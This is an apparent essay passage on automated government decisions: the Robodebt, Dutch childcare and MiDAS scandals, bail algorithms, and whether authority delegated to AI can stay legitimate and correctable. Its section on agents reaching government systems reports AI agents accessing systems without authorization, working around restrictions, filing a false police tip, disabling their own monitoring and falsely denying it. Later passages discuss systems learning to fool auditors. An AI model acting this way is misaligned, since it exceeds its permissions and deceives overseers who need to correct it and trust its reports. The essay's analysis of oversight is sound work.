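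In Poland, the state itself disappeared. By 1500 England and the territory of modern Poland each had presses in three cities, so printing doesn't explain why their histories diverged. Polish nobles kept their serfs and their privileges, and from the mid-seventeenth century a single member of parliament could block all its business. Neighbouring monarchies meanwhile built much larger armies. Poland abolished the veto in its 1791 constitution, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

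With such cases included, history still supports the claim that institutions can adapt to technologies they weren't designed for. It also suggests that powerful people will resist, and that reform often comes only after a disaster. It doesn't guarantee that the result will be good or lasting. Germany, for example, became a full democracy in 1919, after military defeat, but ceased to be one in 1933.

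These cases also can't provide a timetable, because the length of the transition depends on which event is taken as its end. The Reformation began 67 years after Gutenberg's press, the peace of 1648 came after 198 years, and England's settlement came after 238. If AI made change ten times faster, those intervals would shrink to roughly 7, 20 and 24 years, and the history of printing doesn't show which one to use. The R Street Institute's essay points out that an English labourer born in 1760 could have died in 1820 still digging ditches, having only heard about steam engines. He would have lived through the industrial revolution but died twelve years before the first Reform Act.

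## What happened when governments automated decisions

Governments have been automating decisions about individual citizens for decades, which offers a closer comparison than printing or railways. The best-documented cases are three scandals: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment fraud in Michigan. They can't show how often automation fails, because systems that work correctly are rarely investigated. But inquiries, auditors and courts have explained in unusual detail how these three went wrong.

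### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income people reported with the pay figures their employers sent to the tax office. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains, the system spread a person's pay evenly over the period under review. If the result was higher than their reported income, the system raised a debt against them.

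Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and stops at an income of A$1,000, the system would find that she had to repay all 13 payments, or A$6,500. In fact she owes nothing. (The amounts and the benefit rule are invented.)

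The government had matched these records for years, but only to select files for review. Officials reviewed about 20,000 a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer, according to the royal commission's overview (Tasmanian Times, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). From September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The designers deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters.

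The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but averaging their income couldn't prove it.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy told it they doubted that averaging was lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. By January 2017, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Ombudsman investigated but accepted the departments' assurances. Members of an appeals tribunal then set aside debts because averaging didn't prove that the money was owed. The department corrected those individual cases but continued the scheme, which was easier because the tribunal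 didn't publish such decisions. In August 2018, outside solicitors drafted an opinion that averaging was unlawful, but nobody asked them to finish it. The government stopped using averaging in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser had rejected the practice and two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later found that one official intentionally misled another department in 2015 and a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others.

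Redress is unfinished. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

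### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch case, software only picked out suspicious applications for childcare benefit, which officials then checked by hand. The software was a self-learning model that used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that the data protection authority later judged the use of this indicator discriminatory.

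Most of the damage came from what officials did after an application had been selected. Under the tax office's "all or nothing" approach, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its benefit for the whole year. Suppose a mother received €12,000 and failed to pay €500 of her own share of the childcare bill. The tax office would reclaim the full €12,000 instead of a proportionate €500, even though she had already spent the money on childcare. If officials also decided that she had been grossly negligent, they would refuse her a repayment plan suited to her income, and she would have to pay €500 a month for two years.

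The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare provider of fraud. In internal documents, it assumed that 80 percent of such parents were in the wrong, but no data supported this figure. In one group of cases, the office kept pursuing the parents after investigators found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

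In 2004, before the law took effect, the government's advisory council recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the benefits office had to run like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised that the office could reduce a benefit in proportion to the error, but the office chose a stricter reading of the law, which he had called merely arguable. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had been criticizing the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010 (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). In 2017, weeks after an Ombudsman's report on several hundred families, a minister told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

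A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed parliament, the government and the courts. It warned that the underlying patterns remained and that "it could happen again tomorrow".

### MiDAS

Michigan automated more of the decision. Its MiDAS software began operating in October 2013 and compared unemployment claims with employers' wage reports. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire.

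According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, claimants had 10 or 14 days to reply to a questionnaire, and if they didn't, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally deceived the state. It did the same if they explained their claim by ticking "I needed the money" or "Someone else filed my claim for me", even if they also denied lying. Because MiDAS searched six years of old claims, many questionnaires went to people who had stopped claiming long before. Some went to addresses from which earlier letters had come back undelivered.

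The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Her case also shows how hard it is to separate human from automated decisions. A staff member had opened the fraud case by hand, and somebody had looked at her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding.

The people who sued counted about 67,000 claimants with fraud findings from MiDAS. The agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent of the findings might have been fully automated. A review found a 93 percent error rate among cases the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017), though people often quote that rate for all cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 more findings. The agency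 had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year. Its estimate of automation implies that staff had some part in most of the 28,000 findings. Human involvement evidently went with a lower error rate, but the rate was still high.

Michigan corrected its system faster than Australia or the Netherlands. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency turned off automatic fraud findings that August. Federal officials then found that the practice had broken the Social Security Act. In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review past findings. Compensation was harder to win. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that two supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. It reasoned that the four plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly made this procedure unlawful (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute,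 Inc*).

### How a bad rule became a mass injustice

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Calculated and raised debts | Selected applications for checks | Flagged claims and often found fraud |
| Faulty rule | Yearly pay arrives in equal amounts | One error cancels a year's benefit | Silence proves intent to deceive |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands of parents | About 67,000 with fraud findings, right or wrong |
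| Time until the practice stopped | About 4 years | About 10 years | 22 months |

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady jobs but fails for those who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to claim benefits. An official applying the rule to one file might have noticed this, but the automated system applied it to hundreds of thousands of files and produced debts faster than anyone could examine them.

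The agencies then made citizens prove their innocence. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted the agency. At that rate, if it sent 20,000 letters a week, 12,000 people would not respond, and the system treated no response as agreement. Some of those who didn't respond had moved house. Others no longer had their payslips or didn't understand what they had to do.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output more than the evidence warrants, probably played some part, but the official findings point to more deliberate causes. Michigan's staff had to follow the same if-then rules as the computer. Australian officials were told to send callers back to the website. Dutch caseworkers assumed from the start that the parents were unlikely to be honest. Staff cannot act as a check on a system if they are not allowed to look at other evidence or do not want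 to.

Appeals did not stop the errors. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, and in Michigan many people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. Dutch parents waited a very long time for a reply to their objections, and the reviewers weren't independent of the people who had made the decisions. In the earlier example of a million benefit claims, appeals failed because reviewers saw the same wrong data as the AI system. Australian tribunal members did see the fault in Robodebt, but this made no difference to people who hadn't appealed.

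### Software or policy?

One way to separate faults in the software from faults in the policy is to ask whether the harm would have continued if the software had worked perfectly. Among other defects, Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because an employer's name didn't match. Fixing every defect would have left the income averaging in place. In 2015 the department had run a version in which staff did the work by hand, and they still used tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied.

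In the Netherlands, the model's use of nationality, a fault in the software's design, affected who came under suspicion. The "all or nothing" approach determined how much those people lost. One person quoted in coverage of the 2023 hearings said, "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision."

Financial incentives encouraged the harsh rules. The Dutch benefits office received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recover that amount each year by cutting incorrect payments. In Michigan, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public (2016), and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

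Automation also removed people who might have hesitated. A contractor recommended automation to Michigan partly to change a culture "where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

All three systems were simple by today's standards, so they are weak evidence about how well a modern AI system would judge a claim, though they are much better evidence about what an agency may do when accusing someone takes almost no effort.

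### The bail study

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of the cases to predict who would miss a court date, using facts such as the charge and criminal record. They then tested it on other cases.

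The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court. In a simulation, following the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

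The algorithm is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If a judge jailed a man because he seemed drunk and hostile in court, the algorithm might rate him safe because neither fact was in his file. Comparing him with released men whose files look the same would then make the algorithm seem better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by comparing judges who see similar defendants but differ in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each have 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 108 miss court. The algorithm then picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail as well. If 50 of those 100 had missed court, 85 missed dates remain, compared with the strict judge's 108, and 200 people are jailed under both approaches. The lenient judge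 released everyone the algorithm would release, so their outcomes are known.

The method can test the effect of jailing more defendants but not of releasing more, so the estimate of 41.9 percent fewer people in jail relies more heavily on assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done. The study was also a simulation, and real judges might ignore the algorithm or defer to it in the wrong cases. Even so, it is strong evidence that officials can be worse than a fairly simple program at a narrow prediction. Robodebt never had a comparable test, because its designers launched it without properly evaluating the pilot.

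### Trials of newer AI

Trials of language models in government have mostly tested office work. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimate.

The Department for Business and Trade studied the use of its 1,000 licences more closely, through diaries, interviews and observed tasks. Its 2025 evaluation found that users were generally satisfied and wrote some documents faster, but were slower and less accurate on a spreadsheet task than colleagues without the assistant. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The models in both trials are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gap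 between what users reported and what evaluators observed is still a reason to distrust surveys of time saved.

Neither trial let AI make decisions about citizens, and there is little good public evidence on AI agents that do. In September 2026 a working group of government officials wrote in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* that the capabilities of AI agents were developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy.

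Even agents that can finish a day's work are less consistent than their best results suggest, and small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent handles a benefit claim in ten steps and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, about 9,600 of the 100,000 claims an office handles in a year would contain at least one mistake.

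### When agents reached government systems

An AI agent may do things that nobody asked for. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

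In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, a small version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

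OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of October. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of this only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI also described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. The company said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

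The known harm was small, and the companies rather than governments were running these agents. But MiDAS, unlike these agents, could take only the actions its designers had written down, so an auditor could find its mistakes by reading the rules. An agency that uses agents would need records that the agents can't alter, since it can't rely on their own reports of what they did. It would also need rules requiring suppliers to report incidents quickly. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know their systems best, took months to tell some of the governments and police affected.

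### What better AI would fix

A current language model could have avoided many of the individual errors. It could have read the Australian woman's payslips and found that her pay stopped halfway through the year. It could have interpreted a Michigan claimant's explanation that her sister had filled in the form, and told both women, in plain words and their own language, what the agency thought they owed and why.

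Australia's Robodebt scheme was expected to save money partly because officials would spend less time dealing with recipients and phoning employers. If an AI agent can make those enquiries for almost nothing, an agency loses its main financial excuse for putting the burden of proof on the citizen.

Robodebt lacked legal authority, and better AI would not have supplied it. The department's lawyers had seen the problem before the first letter went out, so an AI adviser would have repeated a warning that people had already set aside. AI might also have made the scheme easier to defend. In 2017 an in-house lawyer wrote an opinion supporting averaging that cited no statute or case, and a language model could have written a much more persuasive one. A model instructed to follow the Dutch "all or nothing" approach could have applied it to every family without error.

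Inquiries have mostly proposed institutional remedies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear path to review and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Anyone who could read Robodebt's rules would have found the averaging quickly. The commission also asked the government to consider a body that could audit such systems. The second Dutch inquiry recommended a right to personal contact with the government.

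These measures would help people challenge a bad decision, but they wouldn't remove an agency's reasons for making it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, thought that whether something like Robodebt could happen again would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

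## Can authority delegated to AI stay legitimate and correctable?

Robodebt is easy to condemn because it was unlawful and often wrong. An AI system that followed the law and made fewer mistakes than officials do would be a harder case. People could still ask what gives it the right to bind those who disagree, which is the question of legitimacy, and whether anyone could correct it or take the work back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes legitimate authority from de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them believe it has a right to rule. People could mistakenly believe the same of an AI system, so their obedience wouldn't show that its authority was legitimate.

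### Guardians and experts

Technocracy is rule by people thought to have superior expertise, instead of by elected or directly accountable decision-makers. An ancient version is guardianship, Plato's proposal to give power to people who know best how to serve the common good and are devoted to it. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, calls guardianship the major rival to democratic ideas. Its defenders compare governing to practicing medicine or flying a plane, where sensible people defer to experts.

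Dahl replies that a patient who takes a doctor's advice still decides whether to have the treatment, and that a government, unlike a doctor, can enforce its decisions with prison. He quotes the old saying that experts belong "on tap, not on top". Like Herbert Simon, he thinks science can't settle how to weigh conflicting goals, such as protecting a wilderness and keeping miners' jobs. Guardians would also have to resist the temptations of power, and Dahl expects any ruling elite to abuse its position within a few years or generations. Finally, someone has to choose the guardians and find a way to remove bad ones.

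AI weakens some of these objections. A very capable system might know more about the effects of policies than any human guardian, and it has no relatives to appoint to office. But the officials and company executives who direct it do have relatives they could favor, and better forecasts don't settle questions of value, such as how much a wilderness is worth. A bad AI guardian could also be harder to remove if nobody else knows how to do its job.

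In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that those people should therefore rule, even if they are honest and well informed. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" (Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, 2006). A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, but most people have never consented to their government.

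Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. He doesn't count some views as reasonable, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule others. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so expertise alone can't justify epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Fairness isn't enough to justify a way of making laws either, since a coin toss is fair but nobody would accept it. The procedure must also tend to produce good decisions. His model is the jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because a trial is better than chance at finding the truth and people with very different views can accept it. By this standard, judging guilt more accurately than juries would not give an AI system the right to jail anyone. The system would also have to be part of a procedure that citizens could reasonably accept.

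The economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities also boss people around. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that some bosses are legitimate and said that his question was a real one. According to the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan used the argument against uninformed and irrational voters, who he said should not have power over others either.

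Estlund, quoted in Landa and Pevnick (2019), argues that epistocracy permanently subjects some people to the rule of certain others, whereas under majority rule today's losers may win the next vote. Landa and Pevnick think this argument defends direct democracy better than representative government, in which a few people also rule the rest. But voters can replace their representatives, while they could replace an AI system that decided every case for decades only if the law gave them a way to do so.

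### Power that nobody can contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life. Someone who has that power dominates the person even without using it. Suppose an agency's AI system can stop any family's benefits without giving a reason, and no court can order it to resume them. Even if the system has not wrongly stopped a payment in ten years, on Pettit's view it still dominates the families. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the test is whether people can effectively contest and control the power over them, so a low error rate is not enough.

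People also have to understand a decision before they can contest it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. This can happen without machines seizing power. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and algorithms make both harder. He separates this concern about opacity from the more familiar concern about governments secretly collecting data. Even if privacy law deals with secret data collection, citizens may still be unable to follow the reasoning behind decisions.

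Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The workers know why the system exists, but can't find anything without the software. He fears that public administration could become like this. He argues that taxpayers must not only know that an algorithm picks out likely evaders, but also be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail.

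He doesn't want to dismantle such systems, because they can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss and might reduce officials' biases. But he doubts that any of the obvious remedies would be enough:

- Human reviewers may not understand the system. If only specialists do, everyone else depends on the specialists, which is epistocracy again.
- Drugs or implants that improve thinking might narrow the gap between people, but not the gap between people and machines.
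- Citizens who record officials' behaviour gain more data, but no better understanding of the algorithm.
- Personal AI assistants could explain decisions, but most people would have to trust whoever built them. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players were often a handicap because they overruled the computer too much.

The objection to assistants also applies to Caputo's hope that courts, Congress and the public will use AI to examine agencies. Assistants from several independent suppliers would help, since disagreements between them would show a citizen which claims to check. She would still be trusting AI on much of what she couldn't check. But she already trusts economists on many things, so Danaher's demand that people understand public decisions may be too strict for any modern government to meet. He admits that deference to experts is normal today, and calls it a compromise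 that we should overcome if we can.

### Authority as a service

The best reply for advocates of delegation is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which requires much less understanding. Raz revised and defended this account in *The Problem of Authority*. On this account, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own judgment, and if acting well in the matter is more important than deciding for oneself.

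Suppose a taxpayer wants to pay what she owes but gets the amount wrong three years in ten, while the tax office's AI system gets it wrong only one time in fifty. She has good reason to accept the system's figure even if she doesn't know how it works. She has no similar reason to let it choose her husband, because making that choice herself is part of what matters.

This authority covers only some people and some questions. The system has no authority over an accountant who makes fewer mistakes than it does, or over how high taxes should be. Citizens have different reasons for action and trust different experts, so many small authorities like this don't add up to a government. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main test doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

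People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* identifies this condition as a weak point in the theory. The carpenter needs independent evidence of the system's error rate, and she may lose it if the tax office stops checking returns by hand. Rost adds that a very capable system might change conditions so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and that it might influence the measures people use to judge it.

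### Central banks as a precedent

Democracies already delegate real power to public bodies whose leaders are not elected, known as non-majoritarian institutions. Central banks are the most developed example. The usual argument for their independence is time inconsistency, which means that policymakers may later have reason to break a promise that was worth making. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977.

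Suppose a government rates each year's results, with invented weights, as

$$4(\pi-\pi^e)-\tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation in percent and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. The first term is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which makes labour cheaper and creates jobs. The second term is the harm from inflation itself. If the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it, keeping the promise scores 0 but 4 percent inflation scores 8, so the government breaks its promise. People then learn to expect 4 percent, so inflation creates no extra jobs and the score falls to −8.

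If the government instead hands the decision to a central banker who gives jobs a weight of 1, she chooses 1 percent inflation. People come to expect that, and the government's own score is −0.5.

The government gains because the banker doesn't share its temptation, and would gain even if she knew no more economics than the finance minister. Advocates of AI in government mostly cite accuracy, speed and cost, so this argument doesn't support most of what they want to delegate. It might support delegating a few tasks where politicians face similar temptations, such as choosing whom to audit. But an AI system wouldn't restrain a minister who could change its instructions overnight, and if nobody could change them, nobody could correct the system.

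Central banks avoid this dilemma through law. A legislature can change the bank's mandate openly, by statute, but the government can't dictate next month's interest rate. Outsiders can judge the bank's performance against a mandate such as an inflation target. Banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, and their leaders have to testify before legislators. Governments can usually replace a governor at the end of her term, but laws often prevent them from dismissing her over policy. The Federal Reserve kept this protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

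Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed tests for delegating power to unelected bodies. In Rost's summary, the tests require a clear but limited mandate, transparency and explicit constraints on scope. Tucker would also have elected politicians make the major choices about values and about who gains and who loses. An AI system that calculates pensions under a detailed statute could pass these tests, but one that divides a health budget between children and the elderly would fail, however good its forecasts were.

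### When the agent understands its overseer better

Legislators can oversee a central bank because they know the inflation rate and can hire economists to question the bank's reasoning. The principal-agent problem becomes much worse when the agent understands its overseer better than the overseer understands it.

Suppose an AI system decides 20,000 licence applications a year and gets 400 wrong in ways that favour certain firms. Auditors check a random 1,000 decisions, which include about 20 of the bad ones. If they can recognize a bad decision 80 percent of the time, they find about 16. If the system has learned to write justifications that satisfy auditors, they might recognize only 5 percent and find about one. They would then have to check 16,000 decisions to find 16 bad ones. Random selection keeps the system from predicting which files will be checked, but it doesn't help the auditors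 recognize bad decisions. Training that rewards convincing justifications could have this effect even if the system has no intent to deceive.

Rost examines an extreme version of this problem. He imagines a superintelligent AI system with authority over one limited area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override the system and must periodically renew its mandate. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He tries out a six-part test on human institutions, then applies it to this system.

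| Dimension | What people must be able to do | Human case | Result for the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Assess the reasons for its power and decisions | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Make it explain itself and face consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
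| Non-domination | Contest its decisions effectively | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Limit it to tasks that lower levels can't do | Parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design may fix |
| Resilience | Keep governing if it fails | Financial regulation since 2008 | Structural failure that better design may fix |

The human cases show how much formal checks depend on circumstances. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus gave up his dictatorship after sixteen days of the six months the law allowed, but Roman society could also enforce its expectation that dictators would step down. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law on collective action by workers. The European Commission withdrew the proposal but cited a lack of support among governments as the reason.

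Limits on the AI authority's scope could erode in three ways. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks because it did earlier ones well. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards. It might also expand into other policy areas because the boundaries between them are vague. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce the boundaries, and that several AI systems checking each other would avoid a single point of failure.

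He also expects checks that now work separately to fail together. If three independent checks each miss 20 percent of abuses, fewer than 1 percent of abuses get past all three. But if all three checks depend on the same overseers understanding the system, they may miss the same 20 percent.

Rost's argument depends on cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed this similarity. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a determined citizen can work through it. A superintelligent system might reason in ways nobody can follow, even with perfect tools for inspecting it.

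This premise is plausible for the system Rost imagines, but mostly because he defines the system as far more capable than any person across many areas of government and expects that advantage to come from reasoning people can't follow. AI can also outperform officials by being faster, cheaper and more patient. An AI system might decide a million benefit claims in steps that any caseworker could check. People can also verify some things they could never have discovered, for example by using a proof checker to confirm a theorem that AI has proved. Rost considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail democratic standards, and replies that human institutions get varied results on his test. But those results can't show that advanced AI will normally be incomprehensible.

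Comparability also matters less where people can see the outcome. Residents may not understand a flood model, but they know whether their town flooded. Comparability matters most where people disagree about what a good outcome is, as with the health budget. Rost himself suggests limiting such an authority to areas where people can judge it by its results.

### Five rules for delegating, applied to a risk threshold

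In his 2025 paper on delegation, Caputo draws five rules from how American law oversees expert agencies. Delegation should have a limited purpose, people should still decide some questions themselves, the system should give reasons, the public should take part, and governments should rely on outside expertise where it is better than their own.

To see how the rules would work, suppose a regulator must decide which new AI models need a full safety evaluation, at $2 million each. A quick test scores each model from 0 to 100 on how much it could help with cyberattacks, and models above a threshold get the full evaluation. The regulator asks an AI system to recommend a threshold, and it produces these (invented) estimates:

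| Threshold | Full evaluations a year | Yearly cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | $80 million | One in 10 years |
| 50 | 70 | $140 million | One in 25 years |

**Limited purpose.** US law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Here, the legislature might tell the regulator to miss at most one dangerous model in 20 years, at the lowest cost. Of the two thresholds, only the threshold of 50 meets that standard.

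**Reserved questions.** Without such an instruction, someone has to decide whether the lower threshold is worth an extra $60 million a year. It prevents 0.06 misses a year, so preventing each miss costs $1 billion. Whether that is too much is a value judgment. Caputo suggests that people might reserve decisions about critical risk thresholds and autonomous military AI for themselves, or at least closely direct any AI that works on them. In his example, AI does the technical work on a threshold, and an accountable person may still have to accept or reject the result.

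**Stated reasons.** Agencies must give their true reasons, not ones they invent afterwards. Suppose the stated reason for the system's recommendation of 50 is that criminals have a new hacking tool. Staff can remove the report about the tool and run the system again. If it still recommends 50, the tool probably wasn't the deciding reason. Nobody can run this experiment on a human adviser, and Caputo thinks methods for inspecting AI reasoning could give courts more assurance than they get from human agencies.

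**Public participation.** A hospital that has suffered an attack may know that criminals already use models scoring 55. A small developer may be able to show that the quick test overrates certain models. The system should have to address both points, and an official should check that it has.

The regulator could rely on AI expertise selectively, using it for the estimates and leaving the choice between them to people. It should also ask who built the system, because a company whose next model will score 55 would benefit from a threshold of 60.

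Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. The rules also assume that the official who approves the threshold could realistically refuse. If she receives twenty recommendations a day and has no staff to rerun any of them, her approval does little more than identify someone to blame.

### When a new government inherits the system

A later government may misuse procedures that an earlier one built for oversight. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that wants to weaken democratic checks and inherits an AI system that reviews official decisions for legality. Such a system needs stable criteria for what it flags. The new leaders can submit a plan, see why the system flags it, and revise it until it passes.

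For example, a minister might want to cut funding to charities that criticize her. She first proposes excluding them by name, then banning "political activity", and the system flags both. It then passes a minimum size requirement that excludes nearly all of them. Human reviewers might have noticed the pattern and refused to cooperate, or told a newspaper.

In Peterson's model, the chance that such a government succeeds in removing effective checks on its power is

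$$F=1-(1-F_0)\,e^{-(\mu_0+\eta x s)}$$

Here $F_0$ is the chance that openly illegal abuse succeeds, $x$ is the share of decisions that go through the system, and $s$ is how standardized its criteria are. The baseline risk of abuse that stays within the rules is $\mu_0$, and $\eta$ measures how much the system adds to it. Safeguards lower $\eta$.

The model does not include estimates, so the table below uses invented values. The baseline $\mu_0$ is 0.05 and $F_0$ is $0.4(1-s)^2$, which falls as standardization makes open abuse easier to catch. The small system handles 10 percent of decisions and the large one 80 percent. Strong safeguards reduce $\eta$ from 1 to 0.25.

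| Standardization ($s$) | Small system | Large system | Large system with strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 43% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 49% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 57% | 22% |

Some standardization reduces the risk in every column. In the large system, further standardization soon raises it again, because insiders have more decisions to experiment with and can reuse what they learn. Peterson therefore distinguishes between records that reduce the risk by helping outsiders audit decisions and stable criteria that help insiders find loopholes. Caputo's Model and System Dossier would help auditors, but the minister's staff could also study it for loopholes.

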